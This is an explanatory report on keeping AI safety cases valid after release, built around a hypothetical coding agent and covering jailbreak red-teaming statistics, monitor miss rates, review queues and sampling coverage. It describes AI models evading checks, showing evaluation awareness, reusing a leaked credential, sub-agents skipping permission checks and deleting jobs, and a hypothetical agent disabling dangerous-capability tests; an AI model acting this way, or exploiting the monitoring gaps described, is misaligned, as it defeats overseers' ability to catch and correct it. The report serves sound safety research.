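# Keeping combined AI safety cases valid after deployment through monitoring and rapid response

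## What a combined safety case argues and what it takes for granted

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Engineers have written safety cases for nuclear plants, aircraft and oil platforms for decades. Since about 2024, AI companies and government institutes have been trying to adapt the method to frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. A combined safety case for a frontier system relies on two kinds of tests run before release. In adversarial tests, people try to make the system help them do harm. In control tests, people play the part of a model that is trying to do harm, to check whether the developer's oversight would stop them.

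The results describe the system as it was during the weeks of testing. Afterwards, users find new ways around the safeguards, the developer updates the model and connects it to new tools, and the staff who check its work have more to check. To keep relying on the original argument, the developer has to monitor the system in use, repair safeguards when they break, and revise the argument when the facts it depends on change.

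### The parts of a safety case

Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, divide a safety case into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. The objective defines "safe enough". In an illustrative sketch, the limit is a probability of 10⁻⁷ per year of causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths. The argument is a hierarchy of claims that, if all true, establish that the objective is met. The developer has to support each claim, such as "the model cannot plan an attack on a power grid", with evidence, which can range from test results to expert opinion. The scope covers who can use the system, with what safeguards, and how long the developer intends the argument to hold. The burden of proof lies with the developer, and reviewers start by presuming that the system is unsafe. The developer therefore has to explain why its test results are enough to establish safety,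 as well as report them.

An assumption is a statement that the argument relies on but does not prove. One assumption in the sketch by Buhl and colleagues holds only while the system stays within set margins. The developer leaves one margin for a year's expected improvement from better prompting and scaffolding (the software around a model that lets it plan and use tools), and another for additional training. Once the system has used up those margins, the developer must prepare a new safety case.

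A defeater is a fact or doubt that, if it holds, breaks a step of the argument. Any assumption could turn out to be false, which would be a defeater. Other defeaters concern the reasoning. For example, the tests may have been sound, but the developer may have concluded too much from them. Because the developer has to show that the system is safe, a defeater that removes a reason for believing this is enough to require more work, even if it doesn't show that the system is dangerous.

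Britain introduced the first formal safety cases in 1965 for its nuclear industry, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). Assurance in energy, petrochemicals and transport had traditionally meant following design rules, but accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s led critics to question whether those rules pushed firms to examine the safety of their systems as a whole. Safety cases later spread to aerospace, defence, healthcare and self-driving cars. Feakins and colleagues describe the safety case as a "through-life" document, which engineers start at the beginning of development and maintain until decommissioning; safety engineers call a neglected one "shelf-ware". The paper cites British military practice, where re-evaluation continues for as long as the equipment is in service.

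The use of safety cases has spread, but Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence that they work. Most practitioners think safety cases are effective, but Buhl and colleagues also acknowledge that critics have warned of a false sense of assurance.

### Adversarial testing and control

Adversarial-testing evidence comes from red teams, the people or programs that try to make the system give harmful help despite its safeguards. A safeguard is any measure that keeps that help from reaching a user, such as training the model to refuse, banning accounts, or running a classifier, a smaller model that reads requests or answers and blocks or flags those it identifies as harmful. Red teams look for jailbreaks, ways of prompting that get a model past its safeguards, and above all for universal jailbreaks, which work across a whole class of harmful requests. The *Risk Report*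 (2026) from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes evidence of this kind for the company's classifiers against chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic tests them through bug bounties, which pay outsiders who find a way through, and other red-teaming.

Control evidence concerns a different adversary, a model that tries to do harm. The red team plays this model to test whether oversight would stop it. Oversight can include automated monitors, human reviewers and limits on what the model may access. The test assumes the model has bad aims, which is useful to a developer who cannot yet determine a model's aims with confidence. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) noted in 2024 that a control test involves many choices: the environment in which the model works, the control mechanisms around it, and the restrictions on the red team. A result means little until the evaluators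 specify these choices, because a monitor that caught everything a restricted red team tried might catch much less from an unrestricted one.

A safety case that covers only misuse or only misalignment leaves an obvious gap. A model could refuse to help any criminal and still sabotage the company that runs it, or it could help criminals effectively without having any bad aims of its own.

AISI calls both kinds of results negative evidence, meaning the failure of a "well-incentivised red team to break safety methods". If capable people tried to break a system and could not, it is reasonable to infer that others will probably fail too, but after release this holds only if the system is unchanged and the others are no more capable. Feakins and colleagues object to how heavily the AI literature relies on this reasoning. In their view, developers call a system safe because they could not find a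 problem with it at deployment, whereas an aircraft engine is safe because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, with tests as one step among many. The objection seems right as far as it goes. Monitoring after release can address the part about the system's later life but not the part about design and training, so a combined case of the sort described here still has that weakness.

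### A running example

Suppose a developer offers a coding agent called Larch. Subscribers connect it to their own code, where it writes programs, runs commands and looks things up online. The developer's engineers use the same model on the company's internal code, including the code that trains and tests future models. A classifier checks subscribers' requests and Larch's answers. When Larch is used internally, an automated monitor checks its actions and flags suspicious ones for human review.

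Developers commonly use a model internally as well as releasing it. Anthropic reports that it deployed Claude Opus 4.6 internally before releasing it, and that its staff use the model in research, model training and security. Internal use can also go wrong in ways that pre-deployment evaluations missed. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built for long tasks that failed in such ways during limited internal use. OpenAI paused access, built new evaluations and added monitoring of whole sequences of actions before restoring limited access.

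Larch's safety case has a top claim and three branches. Under each branch stand the things that must stay true after release.

- Top claim: for one year after release, Larch does not pose an unacceptable risk of catastrophic harm, whether subscribers or the developer's own engineers are using it.
  - Misuse branch: outsiders cannot get help from Larch that would let them cause catastrophic harm. The evidence is adversarial testing, in which a red team worked for several weeks and found no universal jailbreak.
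    - Same model: subscribers are using the model that the red team attacked.
    - Same tools: Larch can do no more on a subscriber's behalf than it could during the test.
    - Attackers no better than the red team, whether in skill, patience or what they learn from one another.
    - Classifier still working, on all the traffic that it ought to cover.
  - Misbehaviour branch: if Larch tried to do harm, oversight would stop it before the damage became serious. The evidence is control testing, in which the monitor flagged the red team's harmful actions and reviewers acted on the flags in time.
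    - Same model: the Larch at work inside the company is no better at hiding harm than the red team was.
    - Same tools: it has gained no new reach into the company's systems.
    - Monitor still working, with a miss rate (the share of harmful actions that it does not flag) no higher than in the test.
    - Reviewers keeping up with the flags, and still reading them with care.
  - Monitoring-and-correction branch: if any of these conditions fails, the developer will notice and bring the risk back down before serious harm follows. The evidence is drills and the record of earlier repairs.
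    - Somebody is checking the conditions themselves, as well as individual conversations and actions.
    - Repairs work, on variants of a problem as well as on the instance that revealed it.
    - Somebody has the authority to restrict or withdraw Larch, and will use it.

The developer has more control over some of these assumptions than others. It decides when to ship a new version of Larch or give it another tool, so it should never be surprised when the "same model" or "same tools" assumption breaks, although in a large company one team may well ship a change that another team's argument rules out. It can measure how well the monitor and the reviewers perform if it makes the effort. It has no control over the attackers, and it learns how good they are mostly from their successful attacks.

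### From a moment to a period

The adversarial and control results support the claim that the risk is acceptable on the day of release, with all conditions in place, but the top claim covers a year. Without the monitoring-and-correction branch, the developer would have to assume that nothing on the list changes during that year, and hardly anyone would accept that assumption for a product in public use.

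A little arithmetic makes the gap visible. Let r₀ be the rate of risk per year while every condition holds, and T the length of the period in years. Suppose that conditions lapse now and then, that lapse number i raises the rate to rᵢ, and that it lasts for a time dᵢ. If the lapses do not overlap, the total risk over the period is roughly

r₀T + Σ (rᵢ − r₀)dᵢ

The tests before release provide evidence about r₀, but they put no limit on dᵢ, the time the developer takes to notice and correct a lapse. In the third branch, the developer promises to keep dᵢ short. With that promise, the developer only has to claim that lapses will be few, mild and short enough for the sum to stay under the limit, rather than that the conditions will hold all year.

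If Larch at its best ran at half the limit of 10⁻⁷ per year from the sketch by Buhl and colleagues, a new jailbreak that multiplied the rate by a hundred would use up the rest of the year's allowance in under four days. The figures are invented, and nobody can yet estimate such rates nearly this precisely, but they show how a system that passed its tests comfortably could breach its objective within a week.

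Correction helps only with harm that takes time to build up, so if one successful attempt on the first afternoon would be catastrophic, the safeguards in the other branches have to prevent it on their own. The branches also share parts. If Larch's internal monitor silently stops working, the misbehaviour branch loses its main protection and the correction branch loses its alarm at once, and dᵢ then runs until somebody finds the fault by chance. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports a similar failure, in which Anthropic ran its contractors' traffic without its bioweapon classifiers for eleven months. The added risk may have been small because the traffic came from contractors rather than the general public, but a gap that long would cover most of Larch's year.

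### Published cases so far

No developer appears to have published a full combined case for a single system. Anthropic's Risk Report of February 2026 comes nearest. It covers outsiders seeking chemical or biological weapons and sabotage by the company's own models, and it describes red-teaming, monitoring and the repair of jailbreaks in one document. Anthropic expects to issue a new edition every three to six months. But the report assesses the company's activities as a whole and gives a separate verdict for each category of risk. Its section on sabotage rests first on the claims that Claude Opus 4.6 has no dangerous coherent goals, that it could not have undermined the assessment that looked for them, and that its ability to reason out of sight is limited. The section then adds monitoring as a mitigation. A control argument would instead assume from the outset that the model has dangerous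 goals and rely on oversight to prevent harm.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, examined the section of Anthropic's Risk Report on automated research, which rates that risk as "very low". In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR (2026) judged that the section did not adequately support its conclusion and expected Anthropic to amend the public text. The section does not cover misuse or sabotage, but a safety case is supposed to survive outside review.

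Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that by August Anthropic had raised its estimate of misalignment risk in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz goes through the August edition claim by claim. The first claim is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Anthropic grants that many of the later claims would fail if this one were false, so evidence of such capabilities would be a defeater for those claims too. Mowshowitz also doubts that the company would notice serious misbehaviour. He cites an evaluation in which its models had unintended access to the open internet 141,006 times, which Anthropic discovered only in a retrospective review after events at OpenAI.

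Two other documents, Anthropic's Sabotage Risk Report for Claude Opus 4.6 and its Alignment Risk Update for Claude Mythos Preview, a later model, address only the misbehaviour branch. The public versions of both contain redactions, so outsiders cannot check every step.

OpenAI has mostly published guidelines for safety cases rather than the arguments themselves. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published in September 2026, calls safety cases "an aspirational north star". Its guidelines apply to reinforcement-learning training and not to deployment inside or outside the company, as The Indian Express noted in *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. By November the company had introduced "new processes such as safety cases" (OpenAI, *Managing frontier AI risk*, 2026) and was judging at each stage whether its combined protections were sufficient for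 the model's capabilities and access. This process resembles a combined case, but a description of it does not let an outsider follow the argument for a particular system.

Researchers have filled in some of the missing parts. AISI staff have sketched a control safety case, and a published safety case for misuse ties its argument to how quickly the developer responds. Larch's tree combines parts of this kind. In *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, AISI researchers Buhl, Hilton and colleagues write that "we can't yet write full and correct safety cases". They do not know, among other things, how to word the top claim, how to quantify confidence in an argument, or how far an evaluation's result generalises beyond the test conditions.

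## Why test results from before release go out of date

How far a test result generalises beyond the test conditions matters more after release, because the conditions change. These changes have five main causes. Some causes weaken mostly one kind of evidence, so a developer that identifies one of them knows which branch of its safety case to check.

### What changes after release

The simplest cause is the number of attackers. A red team may have ten people and a couple of months, while a popular product may have millions of users. Even if very few of them attack it, those few can soon spend more hours on it than the red team did. This weakens evidence from adversarial testing. It has little effect on control evidence, where the adversary is the model, although heavier use gives a badly behaved model more chances to act.

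Attackers also share techniques. Once somebody posts a working jailbreak, others can use it without the skill or patience it took to find. For *AI Security Leaderboard*, a comparison of safeguards by the non-profit FAR.AI, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) took most of their techniques from published papers, code repositories, and the forums and chat servers where people trade and improve jailbreaks. They adapted most of these techniques instead of copying them, because developers patch the exact prompts that circulate widely, but the mechanism behind a prompt can still work with new wording. Larch's red team may know every public technique in March and be well behind by June. Sharing, too, mostly affects evidence from adversarial testing, though a model with web access could in principle read about the monitors it works under.

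Changes to the model, its tools or its safeguards affect both kinds of evidence. The developer makes many of these changes, but users make some too. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compared the best models in minimal scaffolds with the best agents built by outside developers. In late 2024, the outside scaffolds raised the average success rate on SWE-bench, a set of software engineering problems, by almost 40%. A subscriber who builds a better scaffold around Larch therefore makes the "same tools" assumption false, even if the developer has changed nothing.

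A new version of a model can be safer in one respect and no safer in others. Timm and colleagues compared Grok 4.3 with its successor, Grok 4.5. Their expert-designed attacks included ten universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5, but in each of the other four subjects, Grok 4.5 had a similar number or more. Some safeguards also have to change with the model. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes classifiers that read a model's internal activity while it writes an answer. Patterns of activity differ between models, so OpenAI trains and tunes these classifiers separately for each model, and test results for the old classifier don't apply to the new one. OpenAI published that card on 9 July and followed it in August with *GPT-5.6 August Updates*, which contains new assessments of capabilities and safeguards for two of the models.

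Test results for control measures often go out of date because newer models can do more unobserved. AISI measured how well GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's flagship at the time, could solve mathematics problems without writing out its reasoning. According to OpenAI, Sol could solve problems that take people about 3.6 minutes, compared with 2.3 minutes for GPT-5.5. AISI considered this favourable because it was below the trend for public models. But when a model needs to write out less of its reasoning, a monitor that reads that reasoning has less to check, so a miss rate measured on GPT-5.5 would be weak evidence about Sol.

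Test results also go out of date when a deployed system meets situations that the tests did not contain. These situations affect both kinds of evidence, but probably control evidence more, because a control test depends so heavily on the environment its designers built. An example that a test designer would have found hard to foresee comes from AISI's own cybersecurity tests. The agents were supposed to attack only a simulated network, but their instructions did not say how they could use the open internet. OpenAI says that Sol, while looking for a way into the simulation, reused a GitHub token (a credential for a code-hosting site) that another company's agent had left in public view.

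Models can also notice that they are being tested. AISI found no confirmed case of Sol sabotaging AI safety research, but it advised caution because the test scenarios were limited and Sol sometimes showed awareness of the evaluation. Sol showed this awareness in 3.2% of ordinary runs and 9% of runs that placed it in the middle of sabotage already under way. Such awareness is a bigger problem for a claim that the model has no bad aims than for a control argument, which assumes that it has them.

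Developers can partly check whether their tests resemble everyday use. OpenAI takes past conversations, has the new model write the final reply, and counts how often those replies break its rules. When it tried this on GPT-5.5, whose actual violation rates it knew, the typical estimate was off by a factor of 1.2. The errors were larger for rarer kinds of violation, mostly in line with chance, and OpenAI cautions that traffic changes over time. A safety case about catastrophe covers events far rarer than any of these violations.

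Finally, the threat changes. In February 2026 AISI announced Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. A red team that finished in January could not have tried it. Timm and colleagues point out that someone refused by one model can try another. Some attackers may therefore turn to Larch when rival companies repair their safeguards. Control evidence also goes out of date when models find forms of evasion that the red team didn't think of. In tests that asked for impossibly good results, AISI found that Sol sometimes seemed to anticipate the checks on its work and took more sophisticated steps than GPT-5.5 to avoid them.

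### What a clean red-team result proves

Even if nothing about the system changed, a clean result would prove less than it seems to. Suppose that attackers find universal jailbreaks independently of one another, at a constant average rate of λ per hour of work. The probability that a red team finds none in H hours is then

e^(−λH)

To get a 95% upper bound on λ, look for the rate at which a clean result would be a one-in-twenty stroke of luck:

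e^(−λH) = 0.05, so λ = −ln(0.05)/H ≈ 3/H

Statisticians call this the rule of three. Any rate above 3/H would have produced at least one find more than 95% of the time, so the clean result is evidence against rates that high, but it does not rule out lower ones.

Suppose ten people attacked Larch full-time for seven and a half weeks, or 3,000 hours, and found no universal jailbreak. The bound is 3/3,000, or 0.001 finds per hour. Suppose also that after release, outsiders spend 50,000 hours a month attacking Larch. At 0.001 finds per hour, they would find 50 universal jailbreaks a month. To exclude an average of more than one a month, the developer would need a bound of 1/50,000 per hour, which would take 150,000 hours of attacks without a find. The same ten people would need about seven years to complete those hours.

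The true rate could be far below the bound, or even zero, but a rate well below the bound can still cause trouble. If λ were 0.0001, a tenth of the bound, the red team would have had a 74% chance of finding nothing in 3,000 hours, and outsiders would still find an average of five universal jailbreaks a month.

The same arithmetic works for control tests, with trials in place of hours. If the monitor flagged all 300 harmful actions the red team attempted, its miss rate could still be as high as 3/300, or 1%. That limit applies only to the kinds of actions the red team tried.

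The assumption of a constant rate is convenient but not very realistic, partly because some hours are worth more than others. Timm and colleagues compared attacks that a computer assembled at random with attacks that an experienced red-teamer built from the same parts. Per attempt, the expert's attacks were universal jailbreaks about 12 times as often as the random ones on Grok 4.5, and about 26 times as often on Gemini 3.1 Pro. The estimate of 50 finds a month is too pessimistic if most of the 50,000 outside hours come from amateurs, but it may be too optimistic if a few hundred of them come from people better than anyone on the red team.

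The rate also varies over time. It rises as attackers build on one another's partial successes, and it can jump when a classifier fails or the developer adds a tool, because the 3,000 clean hours were then spent testing a system that no longer exists. It may fall once people have tried the obvious ideas. Red-teamers who spend weeks on variations of one idea have done fewer independent hours of searching than they logged. Much of the searching is also automated now. OpenAI used over 700,000 GPU-hours to look for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6, and nobody has a reliable way to convert those into hours of human work.

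These errors point in different directions, and there is no reason to expect them to cancel out. The bound is useful for showing that evidence is too thin to support a claim, but much less useful for showing that the evidence is sufficient.

### Two tests of the same model

FAR.AI's leaderboard shows how much models differ in their resistance to attacks that require few resources. Timm and colleagues assembled 67 techniques, such as fictional framings, false claims of authority and encoded text. These can be combined in over 100 million valid ways, so the team tested each model on a sample of 1,000 random combinations and 500 chosen by an expert. The harmful requests covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats.

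An attack counted as a universal jailbreak if it passed three rounds. It had to work on at least half of eight requests in a subject, then on at least half of 24 new ones, and finally on at least 75% of all 72 requests in that subject. The main results date from the summer of 2026, and the team tested Sol, Fable 5 and Grok 4.5 in the week of 13 July.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert-designed attacks | Average cost of finding one by random search |
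|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (SpaceXAI) | 63 | 385 | about $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google DeepMind) | 18 | 231 | about $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | over $14,200 |

FAR.AI's launch post, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), claims that $58 was enough to extract harmful information from Grok 4.5 in every subject. The technical report does not support this, because it records no universal jailbreak for biology on any of the four models.

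The $14,200 figure comes from the rule of three. The search found nothing, so there was no average cost per find. Timm and colleagues instead used three finds in the formula, which is roughly the highest expected number consistent with finding none, at 95% confidence. This gives a lower bound on what an attacker would have to spend if they used FAR.AI's tools and methods. The automatic graders also missed 23.6% of the real jailbreaks in a human-labelled sample. That probably matters little for the two strong models, because human reviewers confirmed no jailbreaks in 100 responses each from the earlier Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5.

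A more important limit is that all the attacks were static. The team fixed each prompt in advance, sometimes with a scripted follow-up, and never adjusted it to the model's reply. Timm and colleagues left out dynamic attacks, which query the model repeatedly and adapt, because of their cost. They acknowledge that dynamic attacks can be especially effective against the most robust models, where static ones tend to stop making progress. Fable 5 was also reportedly bypassed within days of its launch.

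AISI got a very different result on Sol. According to OpenAI's system card, AISI tested the safeguards in several rounds and found universal jailbreaks for cyber misuse in every round, often within hours. Some of them let the model carry out long tasks, such as discovering vulnerabilities and developing exploits, and did not appear to reduce its abilities. OpenAI worked to reproduce and fix each jailbreak AISI reported, but AISI expects further testing to find similar ones. AISI does not seem to have published the finding itself, since its list of posts up to late October 2026 has no entry on Sol's safeguards. The only public account is therefore OpenAI's, though OpenAI had no obvious commercial reason to invent it.

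The two results are compatible because the tests differed in several important ways. AISI's testers could refine their attacks between attempts. They also had what OpenAI calls "extensive grey box access", which let them see things real attackers can't, including the exact wording of the policy, the safety monitor's reasoning, and how the classifiers had labelled each attempt as soon as they made it. AISI's jailbreaks also worked in long agentic tasks, while FAR.AI tested only chat responses. Finally, FAR.AI tested Sol after its launch, when OpenAI had already begun repairing the weaknesses that AISI reported.

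The two results bear on different safety-case claims. FAR.AI's result supports the claim that someone who combines mostly public techniques without adapting them will probably not break Sol cheaply. AISI's result contradicts the claim that skilled people with inside information cannot break it. A misuse branch needs an intermediate claim about skilled people without inside information, which neither test measured directly. OpenAI hired four private red-teaming organisations for more than a month, but they also had more access than an outsider would. If they had failed to break the system, that would have been strong evidence that outsiders could not, but it is harder to tell from their successes whether outsiders could. OpenAI reports that before launch it fixed everything they found.

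### How much harder jailbreaking has become

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, announced in December 2025, compares two models released six months apart, between 2024 and 2025. An expert needed 40 times as long to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse on the later model. The British government's announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, describes this as a rise from minutes to several hours. AISI still found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested.

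That record ought to make a reviewer suspicious of Larch's 3,000 clean hours. Either Larch is much better defended than anything in AISI's report, or its red team was much less capable than AISI's. The second explanation seems at least as likely, and 3/H is the same in both cases.

More recent jailbreaks have still taken hours to develop. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that AISI took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for cyber misuse of GPT-5.5, and could not verify OpenAI's final fix because of a configuration problem. These cases do not show that safeguards have stopped improving, because they concern cyber misuse rather than biology, and the testers may have improved too. In a talk published by FAR.AI, *State of Jailbreaks*, AISI's Xander Davies attributes the 40-fold gain to companies' targeted investment, for example in separate classifiers,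 rather than to more capable models. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* quotes a similar explanation from AISI's report. A developer therefore cannot assume that its next model will be harder to jailbreak just because it is more capable.

Attacks are taking more effort, which is progress even though no system has become unbreakable. If the rate of finds fell 40-fold, the 50 finds a month in the Larch example would become about one. Many would-be attackers will give up after an afternoon, and those who persist will make more failed attempts, each of which gives the developer another chance to notice them and ban their accounts. OpenAI makes a related argument about cyberattacks, which take dozens or hundreds of exchanges with the model. If an attacker needs a new jailbreak for each exchange, the work adds up quickly and the model's help gets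 worse. OpenAI therefore concentrates on universal jailbreaks, which spare the attacker from finding a new one each time.

Other companies can make the same progress. Timm and colleagues credit the strongest safeguards to more than a year of work on layered defences, in which several independent checks can each catch what the others miss. Developers have described these methods publicly, so the gap between $58 and $14,200 is probably due more to effort than to secret techniques.

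Still, only the first attacker has to pay to find a jailbreak. Once someone has spent $20,000 on a universal jailbreak and posted it online, others can use it for almost nothing, and an organised group could afford that sum anyway. In the formula for Larch's risk over the year, better safeguards reduce the number of lapses but don't shorten dᵢ, the time a lapse lasts once somebody has found a way through.

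## Auditing flagged actions while the system runs

A lapse starts when a safeguard fails, even if nobody notices, so the developer can shorten it only by detecting the failure sooner. The main way to do this is to audit the system while it is in use, by having people or other AI models check the actions its monitor flags.

### One action from log to verdict

Suppose an engineer at the company that develops Larch asks Larch to speed up a test suite, which includes the tests for dangerous abilities that the company runs on every new model. Larch edits a settings file so that the slowest of these dangerous-ability tests no longer run. This could be a clumsy shortcut, or Larch could be hiding what the next model can do.

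The software around Larch logs the edit, together with the engineer's request, Larch's earlier steps and its permissions at the time. The log needs to be stored where Larch cannot alter it. According to a summary on METR's *Updates* page, METR argued in October 2026 that developers should treat the tools they use to observe AI systems as security-critical, because the systems are starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour.

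The monitor reads the log entry and gives it a score between 0 and 1 for how suspicious it looks. Larch's edit gets 0.87, which is above the developer's threshold of 0.8, so the monitor flags it and it joins a queue. An AI reviewer reads the whole session instead of the single step, then either dismisses the flag or passes it to a human. The human reviewer talks to the engineer, looks at what else Larch did that day, and records a verdict of harmful, harmless or unclear.

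If the verdict is "harmful", the developer ends the session, restores the missing tests, runs them on any model that skipped them, and may take Larch off internal work. If a subscriber's request for help with an attack had triggered the flag, the developer would ban the account. Any clear verdict, including "harmless", also gives the monitor's builders a labelled training example and changes the developer's estimate of how often harm occurs, on which the safety case depends. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* commits the company to documenting why it considers a model's risks acceptable, including "reasonably foreseeable conditions under which the justification may no longer hold". Reviewers with a list of these conditions can recognise a verdict that affects the whole argument.

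### Blocking at once or reviewing afterwards

In this example, Larch made its edit before anyone reviewed it. A developer can instead run the monitor before an action takes effect and block the action if it scores too high. Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report lists the two measures separately, as "real-time classifier guards" and "offline monitoring". *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes how Anthropic has used both on its own evaluations. A new classifier looks for models that are aggressively probing or trying to escape their testing environment, blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a human. Anthropic also ran monitors over transcripts of recent evaluations to look for escapes that had already happened.

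Only blocking flagged actions protects against irreversible harm, but every false alarm then interrupts someone's work. If the monitor flags 0.1% of harmless actions, a task of 500 harmless actions has a 39% chance of containing at least one flag (1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰). Few subscribers would keep paying for an agent that stopped that often. Developers will therefore usually block only the actions with very high scores and leave other suspicious ones for review.

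Reviewers can take more time, use a larger model and compare sessions because nobody is waiting for an answer, but their review may come too late. Reviewing Larch's edit the next morning is soon enough if no new model has gone through the shortened tests, but a review the next morning would be too late if Larch had sent the company's model weights to an outsider. For each kind of harm in the safety case, the developer has to work out whether a review would come in time.

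Both measures can also fail together. The Next Web reports that a single setting turned off both blocking and the recording of flags for Anthropic's contractors, so reviewers had no flags to review for eleven months. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's reading of that report, says Anthropic later had another model search the transcripts it had retained. The model flagged 62 transcripts outside red-teaming, and Anthropic found no evidence of concerning misuse in them. How reassuring this is depends on how much the model missed, but retaining the transcripts made the search possible.

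### Ten thousand flags a day

Suppose Larch takes 10 million actions a day, of which one in a million is harmful. The monitor flags 90% of harmful actions and 0.1% of harmless ones. Each day it produces

10 × 0.9 = 9 real flags

9,999,990 × 0.001 ≈ 10,000 false flags

Fewer than one flag in a thousand is real, even though the monitor sounds accurate. This is the base-rate problem. When harm is rare enough, even a low false-alarm rate produces far more false flags than real ones. In a control test where half the actions are harmful, 99.9% of the same monitor's flags would be real, so a developer that looks only at its control tests could badly underestimate how many reviewers it needs.

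If each review takes five minutes, reviewing a day's 10,000 flags takes more than 800 hours, which is a day's work for over 100 people. Larch's developer has a team of six, who can review 500 a day. If they review flags in order of arrival, the queue grows by about 9,500 a day, and a flag raised on day 10 is reviewed around day 200. If they choose flags at random, they see a real flag roughly every two days, and although the monitor flags 90% of harmful actions, a person reviews only 4.5% of harmful actions. The monitor's miss rate is exactly what the control test measured, but the misbehaviour branch has lost most of its support because the reviewers cannot keep up.

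Ranking the flags by score helps a great deal. If six of the nine real flags are among the day's 500 highest scores, the same team finds six harmful actions a day instead of one every two days. But nobody reads the other 9,500 flags, and a careful adversary would try to keep its harmful actions among them. The team could reserve 50 of its daily reviews for random draws from these lower scores. With three real flags in 9,500, the draws would find one only about every two months, so they are mainly useful for noticing a large change, such as a new jailbreak that the monitor scores too low.

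An AI reviewer can shrink the queue before people see it. If it dismisses 98% of the false flags and keeps 95% of the real ones, about 200 false and eight or nine real flags remain, which six people can easily read. The developer has to test this reviewer as carefully as the monitor, because nobody will look again at any real flags it dismisses. The reviewer also shouldn't simply be another copy of Larch, because a control argument cannot rely on Larch's judgement of itself.

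### How much of the traffic a monitor reads

The example assumes that the monitor reads all 10 million actions. Anthropic's internal monitors, which are themselves Claude models, read much less than that, probably because running a large model over everything is expensive. This is the coverage in the August 2026 Risk Report, as ai.rud.is summarises it:

| Internal traffic | What the monitor reads | Share it covers |
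|---|---|---|
| Output with extended reasoning, from common agent scaffolds | Output only | All |
| Output with extended reasoning and signs of tool use | Output only | 5% |
| High-impact tool calls from common coding-agent scaffolds | Prompt and output | 25% |
| Other programmatic traffic with signs of tool use | Prompt and output | 0.2% |
| Everything else | Prompt and output | 0.02%, inconsistently |

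A second stage filters out false positives and leaves about 50 trajectories (whole sequences of actions) a week for Anthropic's control researchers to read. A small team can manage that number, but it depends on how much traffic is sampled. According to ai.rud.is, all the cyber incidents that led Anthropic to raise its misalignment rating happened in traffic that it sampled at 0.2%. At that rate, a single harmful action has a one in 500 chance of reaching the monitor. If an agent took 100 harmful actions and each was sampled independently, there would be an 18% chance that at least one reached the monitor. Sampling at this rate works well for faults that recur thousands of times, but it would probably miss rare, serious ones.

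The monitoring system missed some activity entirely. An Anthropic employee whose AI use the company was not logging gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent started sub-agents that skipped permission checks, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic found out from the damage, and it believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs but cannot confirm this without a record. It has since added controls that would very likely have blocked the sub-agents from skipping the checks, though its monitoring still does not cover all employees or all use of sensitive clusters.

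### Estimating what the monitor misses

When Anthropic reviewed its past evaluations, it found three incidents in which its models had broken into real computer systems. In a follow-up letter, the office of US Representative Casar asked whether Anthropic could now affirm that these were the only ones. According to the letter, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs, but Mowshowitz takes that figure as the number of runs in which models had unintended internet access. If the letter is right, Anthropic found about one incident per 47,000 runs reviewed. To answer the question, Anthropic would also need to know how often its review missed an incident.

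Reviewers can estimate how many harmful actions the monitor misses by reading a random sample of unflagged actions, but a tight estimate requires a very large sample. Suppose Larch's reviewers read 3,000 and find nothing harmful. By the earlier 3/H rule, with H now counting actions instead of hours, up to 0.1% of unflagged actions could be harmful, or about 10,000 a day. In the example, the monitor misses one a day. To lower the bound to ten a day, the reviewers would have to read three million actions without finding a harmful one, which would take more than 16 years if they read 500 a day.

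Auditors can do better by sampling where the monitor is most likely to have missed something. If they draw their 3,000 actions from the 100,000 unflagged actions with the highest suspicion scores and find none harmful, that implies at most about 100 harmful actions a day in that group. But they learn nothing about actions that the monitor scored as plainly innocent, and a skilled adversary's actions could well be among those.

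Real harmful actions are rare, so testers can plant known cases to estimate how often the monitor misses them. They might mix 300 seemingly harmful actions into ordinary traffic, made safe by, for example, targeting dummy systems. If the monitor flags all 300, its miss rate on cases like these is probably below about 1%. If it flags 270, the miss rate is about 10%, give or take three or four percentage points. Testers can also plant cases in the review queue to check whether tired reviewers are still reading carefully.

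The weak point is the phrase "cases like these". Let w be the share of real harm that resembles the planted cases, m₁ the miss rate on that share, and m₂ the miss rate on everything else. The overall miss rate is

m = w·m₁ + (1 − w)·m₂

If the planted cases represent 80% of real harm and the miss rate on those kinds of harm is 1%, the overall miss rate could still be as high as 21%, because nobody has measured the miss rate on the other 20%. Planting another thousand cases of the same kinds would hardly change this, so the testers need new kinds of cases. They also cannot be sure what share of real harm the planted cases represent, because that depends on harm they have never seen.

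With an estimate of m, the developer can convert the cases it confirms into an estimate of all harmful actions:

N = C / (s(1 − m))

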